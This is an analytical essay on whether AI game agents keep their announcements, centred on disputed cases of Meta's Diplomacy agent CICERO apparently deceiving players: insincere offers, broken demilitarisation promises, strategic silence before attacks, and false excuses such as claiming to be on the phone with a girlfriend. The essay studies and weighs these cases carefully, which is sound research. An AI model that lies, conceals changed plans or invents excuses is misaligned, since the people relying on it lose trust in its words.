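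Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, and increased it in five, all of which used social or team descriptions. With messages, agents also chose the jointly beneficial action more often and earned more.

Two of the four models, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3, account for most of the effect. Without messages, they switched more than 90% of the time, usually alternating between the two actions. Messages cut their switching by 83 and 74 percentage points, compared with 15 for Gemma 2 and 8 for Falcon 3. All four models are small (7 to 9 billion parameters), so stronger models may behave differently.

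Some of the effect may depend little on the messages' content. The researchers replayed recorded games and changed only the latest message. For Qwen, a real message from the partner reduced expected switching by 12.9 points, and unrelated text reduced it by 7.4. The partner's last action also changed how messages affected all four models.

The study measures whether agents repeat their actions, not whether they keep their promises. An agent that announces cooperation and then refuses to cooperate in every round would count as perfectly steady. Its partner could predict its actions well, but only by ignoring its messages. Researchers would have to compare each announcement with the action that followed to find out whether the messages deserved trust.

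### Can an agent be too consistent?

One argument against perfect consistency is that opponents can exploit it, for example when an honest message reveals a planned attack. Bakhtin and colleagues' answer for CICERO was to leave the attack unmentioned instead of lying about it.

Discretion can fail because silence can also reveal an agent's plans. Farrell and Rabin describe a job applicant who knows which of two tasks an employer needs done but wants to be hired as a manager before revealing it. She prefers to stay quiet whichever task it is, so her silence doesn't reveal the answer. Germany, by contrast, usually wants to say so if it plans to leave Norway alone, so England may take silence about Norway as a warning. Germany could avoid this by sometimes staying quiet when its plans are peaceful, but it would then lose some chances to coordinate.

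Another danger is that a player who always keeps agreements becomes easy to exploit, as happened to the Baseline Negotiators. The Sanctioning Agents never broke a contract either, but they defended themselves well when there were enough of them. An agent can keep all its promises and still refuse to make new ones to a player who has cheated it.

A consistent agent also gives up the chance of a well-timed betrayal at the end of the game. Against six Sanctioning Agents, that chance was worth little. If every game had a winner, the Learned Deviator's 1.7% advantage would raise its share of wins from an equal 14.3% to about 14.5%. A consistent agent would give up much more among Baseline Negotiators, who keep making deals with a player that has already betrayed them.

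## Is a broken announcement deception if nobody meant to deceive?

If Germany promises to go to Sweden and attacks Norway instead, England suffers the same loss whether Germany lied, changed its plan or wrote the wrong order. Most people would call the lie deception and the wrong order an accident. The change of plan is harder to classify, and it matters most for CICERO, because Meta's researchers blame its broken promises on changes of plan. Critics who read the game transcripts call some of those broken promises premeditated lies. The two sides disagree about both what CICERO planned and what counts as deception.

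### Definitions with and without intent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving people, which is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to believe. It is still a lie if nobody believes it, but then nobody has been deceived. People can also deceive without making a statement, for example by packing a bag as if leaving on holiday in order to catch a thief.

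The entry discusses a story by Sartre in which a prisoner tells his captors that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The prisoner believes this is false, but the comrade is there. He lied without deceiving his captors about the hiding place. Germany does much the same if it promises to go to Sweden while planning to attack Norway, then changes its mind and goes to Sweden.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm and Feehan proposed a much broader definition in 1977, under which you deceive people if you cause or allow them to acquire or keep a false belief, whether or not you mean to. Suppose Steffi wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul, who believes her. By this definition Steffi deceived Paul, though many other philosophers would say she only misled him. An intermediate definition counts allowing a false belief to continue as deception,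 but only if it is intentional.

Definitions that require intent are hard to apply to machines. In *Defining Strategic Deception*, Thormann (2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs and intentions. *AI Deception* avoids the problem by defining deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, such as winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating human text. Its appendix adds that many philosophers identify beliefs and goals by the role they play in behaviour, so a machine might have them without being conscious.

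By that standard, CICERO's plan is a lot like an intention, because it determines CICERO's orders and shapes its messages. Anything resembling a wish for England to believe something false is harder to find in CICERO. The closest part is the value-based filter, which rejects some messages that would hurt CICERO's score.

The rules of Diplomacy also complicate the definition of lying. Some philosophers hold that people lie only when they think they are vouching for what they say. A negotiator who names a "final" price may not be doing that. Diplomacy players all know that promises aren't binding, so on this view an insincere promise might not be a lie, though it could still deceive anyone who believed it.

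### How the definitions treat the four failures

The table shows how four definitions apply to the four ways that a player's moves can fail to match its messages, assuming that the partner believed the announcement and the announced move never happened.

| | Intentionally causes a false belief | Intentionally causes or allows one | Causes or allows one, intended or not | Systematically causes them in pursuit of another outcome |
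|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insincere message | Yes, if the sender knew it was false | Yes, if the sender knew it was false | Yes | If it is part of a pattern |
| Uncorrected change of plan | No | Yes, if the sender knowingly stayed silent | Yes | If it is part of a pattern |
| Failed execution | No | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Impossible promise | Only if the sender knew | Only if the sender knew | Yes | If it is part of a pattern |

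A human player who sends an insincere message nearly always knows that it is false. CICERO's language model could contradict CICERO's planned moves by mistake, so an insincere message from CICERO is not necessarily intentional deception.

The definitions disagree most about an uncorrected change of plan. Suppose Germany sincerely tells England that it will go to Sweden, then switches to Norway without saying so. England's belief about Germany's plan was true but is now false, and Germany's silence keeps it in place. Fallis, in *Lying and omissions*, argues that leaving things unsaid can mislead as badly as an outright lie, and that silence can itself be a lie when people would take it as a message. Silence after a promise is a plausible example, because England will take it to mean that the promise still stands.

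Wongkamjan and colleagues count an uncorrected change of plan as deception even if the player didn't mean to deceive, because it affects what the partner believes and decides. They accept that some broken commitments are honest mistakes and therefore not lies.

*We need to talk about Cicero* argues that whether a broken agreement is deceptive depends on how people handle a change of mind. Suppose two people agree to rent a flat together, and then one of them gets a dream job in another town. If that person tells the other immediately, they have broken the agreement without deceiving anyone, but if they say nothing for weeks, their behaviour starts to look like deception. The essay therefore criticises *AI Deception* for requiring an honest commitment to be both sincere when made and kept afterwards, since this would make even a change announced in good time dishonest.

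England can apply only the broadest definition on its own, because it knows that it believed Germany and can see from the orders that the belief was false. The definitions that require intent depend on what Germany knew and planned, and the last one depends on how Germany behaves over many turns or games. But the broadest definition also counts an ally who wrote down the wrong order by mistake as a deceiver.

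### What if the designers could have prevented it?

Lawyers have another way to deal with unintended harm. In *Learning from Lawyers about Deception*, Shiffrin points out that several areas of law recognise negligent deception, and argues that philosophers should too. Klass, in the *University of Colorado Law Review*, likewise describes a law of deception that covers wrongfully caused mistakes and misunderstandings as well as lies.

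In CICERO's case, the designers would be responsible for any negligence. They built it to recompute its plan after every message, so they knew some of its promises would become false before the deadline. Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, wrote on Twitter in 2022 that CICERO's messages matched its current plans but that it sometimes changed its mind. Yet no part of the system was designed to tell a partner about the change.

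CICERO could sometimes have corrected its announcement without hurting its position, for example if it was playing Germany and moved its fleet to Denmark instead of Sweden. When the new plan is to attack the recipient, a correction warns the victim, so staying silent looks less like carelessness and more like concealment.

The designers could have used CICERO's existing filters to find promises that needed correcting. Whenever the plan changed, CICERO could have rechecked its last message to each player and sent a correction if the message no longer matched the plan, unless the correction would badly damage its position. But this filtering raised so many false alarms that CICERO might have sent many needless corrections in a five-minute turn. The designers would have needed a better detector, or a direct comparison of the old and new orders for the units CICERO had discussed.

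It is also unclear what Diplomacy players owe one another. Shiffrin suggests that negligent deception can be wrong even when intentional deception about the same information is permissible, and that responsibility depends on how people in a relationship rely on each other for information. A Diplomacy player accepts the risk of deliberate betrayal, but might reasonably object to an ally who wastes their turn by neglecting to mention a harmless change of plan.

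### The disputed transcripts

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled CICERO's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but acknowledge that the dialogue occasionally contradicted CICERO's plans. *AI Deception*, a 2024 paper in *Patterns*, rejects their description and calls CICERO "an expert liar". It also disputes Lewis's statement that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab", but its discussion omits his explanation that he meant the actions CICERO currently planned.

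The most serious accusation concerns a game in which CICERO played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would help defend the region. It then told Germany that they were ready to attack and added, "England thinks I'm supporting him". *AI Deception* argues that CICERO can't have changed its mind, because it had planned the attack with Germany before it made the offer to England.

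The order of the messages makes a lie plausible but doesn't prove one. CICERO could have planned the attack, switched to helping England during their conversation, and then switched back, so that each message matched its plan at the time. But this explanation requires two reversals, while an insincere offer requires only one language model error that the filter failed to catch. In testing, the filter missed about a third of such errors. The offer was also conditional on someone invading. If Germany was to move into the North Sea, the offer may barely have conflicted with CICERO's own orders, and the filter checked only those.

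An insincere or misleading offer therefore seems more likely than two changes of plan. Even if CICERO changed its plan twice, it left England relying on an offer that no longer held. The last message to Germany mentions England's mistaken belief, which the language model could infer because its input included CICERO's conversations with every player.

In the same game, CICERO agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, then soon suggested to Germany that the two of them attack England. A change of plan is a better explanation here because the promise came first, although CICERO could already have been planning the attack. It could also have sincerely agreed to keep its units out of the zone that turn, with only a rough prediction of its later moves.

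*We need to talk about Cicero* repeats a commenter's suggestion that when CICERO promises a demilitarised zone, it may only be using a phrase that winning players tend to write in that position. That suggestion is probably too dismissive, because the language model learned from messages paired with orders.

In another game, CICERO played Austria and broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia, a human player, by attacking. When Russia asked why, CICERO answered that it had expected Russia to take easy gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. The transcript does not show when CICERO decided to break the agreement.

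CICERO's explanation for the attack may itself be false. The language model received the planned orders but not the planner's predictions or its reasons for choosing them, so it could only write a reason that a human might give in the same position. If the planner had predicted a Russian attack, the explanation would have been true by luck.

The fourth example doesn't involve a plan, so a change of plan can't account for the false statement. CICERO's servers went down for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, one of its developers, posted the exchange on Twitter. *AI Deception* attributes the reply to a goal of winning by building trust, but the language model may have imitated how people explain an absence. The survey's definition of deception includes imitation among the outcomes other than truth, so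 such excuses could still count as deception if CICERO made them regularly.

### How much do four examples prove?

The survey's researchers found the two cases from the North Sea game by examining transcripts, and took the other two from earlier accounts, including Dinan's post. The filter's test results suggest that CICERO sent roughly 48 messages in the league that contradicted its plan, so a search of the transcripts should turn up some of them even though about 99% of the messages matched the plan. The examples show that CICERO sometimes misled people, but they don't support the survey's stronger claim that it "systematically betrayed its allies". To support that claim, the researchers would also have had to count the agreements that CICERO kept.

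*AI Deception* also says that repeated deception helped CICERO win the North Sea game, where it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. But CICERO was playing France, and in 180 games between copies of CICERO, Wongkamjan and colleagues found that playing France was worth 2.8 more supply centres than playing Russia, a power of middling strength. The most useful form of communication added only 0.2 centres compared with sending random messages, and the margin of error included zero. People may respond to messages differently from copies of CICERO, but a large win is weak evidence that the lies worked.

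### Silence and excuses

Markus Zijlstra's account in the collection by Dharna and colleagues suggests that CICERO misled people more often by leaving things out than by lying. Zijlstra says that CICERO generally didn't lie about its moves, which made strategic sense because each lie makes the victim less likely to trust the liar again. But it often went silent before an attack, and sometimes when an ally had rejected its proposal and suggested a plan that was worse for CICERO.

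Andrew Goff told Vice that CICERO learned not to volunteer information but would usually answer a specific question honestly. Both accounts could be right if CICERO answered when the truth did little harm and otherwise stayed silent. Players would then get less information on the turns when they most needed it.

Whether this silence was deceptive depends on what CICERO had already said. If it had promised nothing, it only left the other player uninformed, which many philosophers distinguish from deception. If it had made a promise and then changed its plan, its silence let the other player continue to hold a false belief. The silence looks intentional when CICERO generated an honest warning and the value-based filter rejected it, because the system then withheld the truth based on how the recipient would react. It looks more like negligence when CICERO never generated a warning.

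The excuses that followed, in which CICERO claimed not to have seen a message in time, are more clearly false statements. They probably don't meet the traditional definition of deception, because the language model received no record of the filters' rejections, so it had no information about why CICERO had been silent. But if the excuses were as common and effective as Zijlstra recalls, they form a pattern, and so fit the definition in *AI Deception* better than the survey's best-known example does.

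Zijlstra also describes being misled by Diplodocus, another Meta agent, in a version of the game without messages. Playing Italy, Diplodocus moved into one of Zijlstra's home centres, then repeatedly supported his Austrian units in ways that had no tactical purpose. Zijlstra took this as an offer to cooperate and left himself a little exposed, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. It had announced nothing, but the effect on Zijlstra was much like that of a false promise. Whether Diplodocus had planned the attack while it was giving the supports is as uncertain as CICERO's plan in the North Sea.

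### What the logs could settle

CICERO's internal records could answer most of the factual questions that the transcripts leave open.

| Disputed behaviour | What the transcript shows | What to look for in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Offer to defend England in the North Sea | CICERO made the offer after agreeing to an attack | The plan when CICERO made the offer, and the plans just before and after it |
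| Demilitarised zone with England | CICERO proposed an attack soon after agreeing | Whether the attack was already in the plan when CICERO agreed |
| Austria's attack on Russia | CICERO broke an agreement and gave a reason | When the attack entered the plan, and whether the planner expected Russia to attack |
| Silence towards an ally | CICERO sent nothing | Whether CICERO wrote an honest message, and which filter rejected it |

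The phone call needs no such check, because CICERO had no girlfriend.

If the logs showed that CICERO's offer to England matched its plan at the time, the charge of premeditation would fail. If the plan already included helping Germany invade, Lewis's statement that all CICERO's messages matched its current plans would be wrong in this case. Even then, the logs would not establish an intent to deceive England. Researchers would also have to check whether the value-based filter had rejected more honest messages because the offer would lead England to make a move more useful to CICERO.

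Wongkamjan and colleagues had CICERO's logged intents for their own 24 games, but used them to study persuasion. Researchers could compare those intents with each promise CICERO broke, and count how many promises were already false when CICERO sent them and how many became false later. Without the original logs, they could rerun CICERO from the disputed positions. Its planning involves random sampling, so a rerun would show which plans were likely, but not which one it had when it wrote to England.
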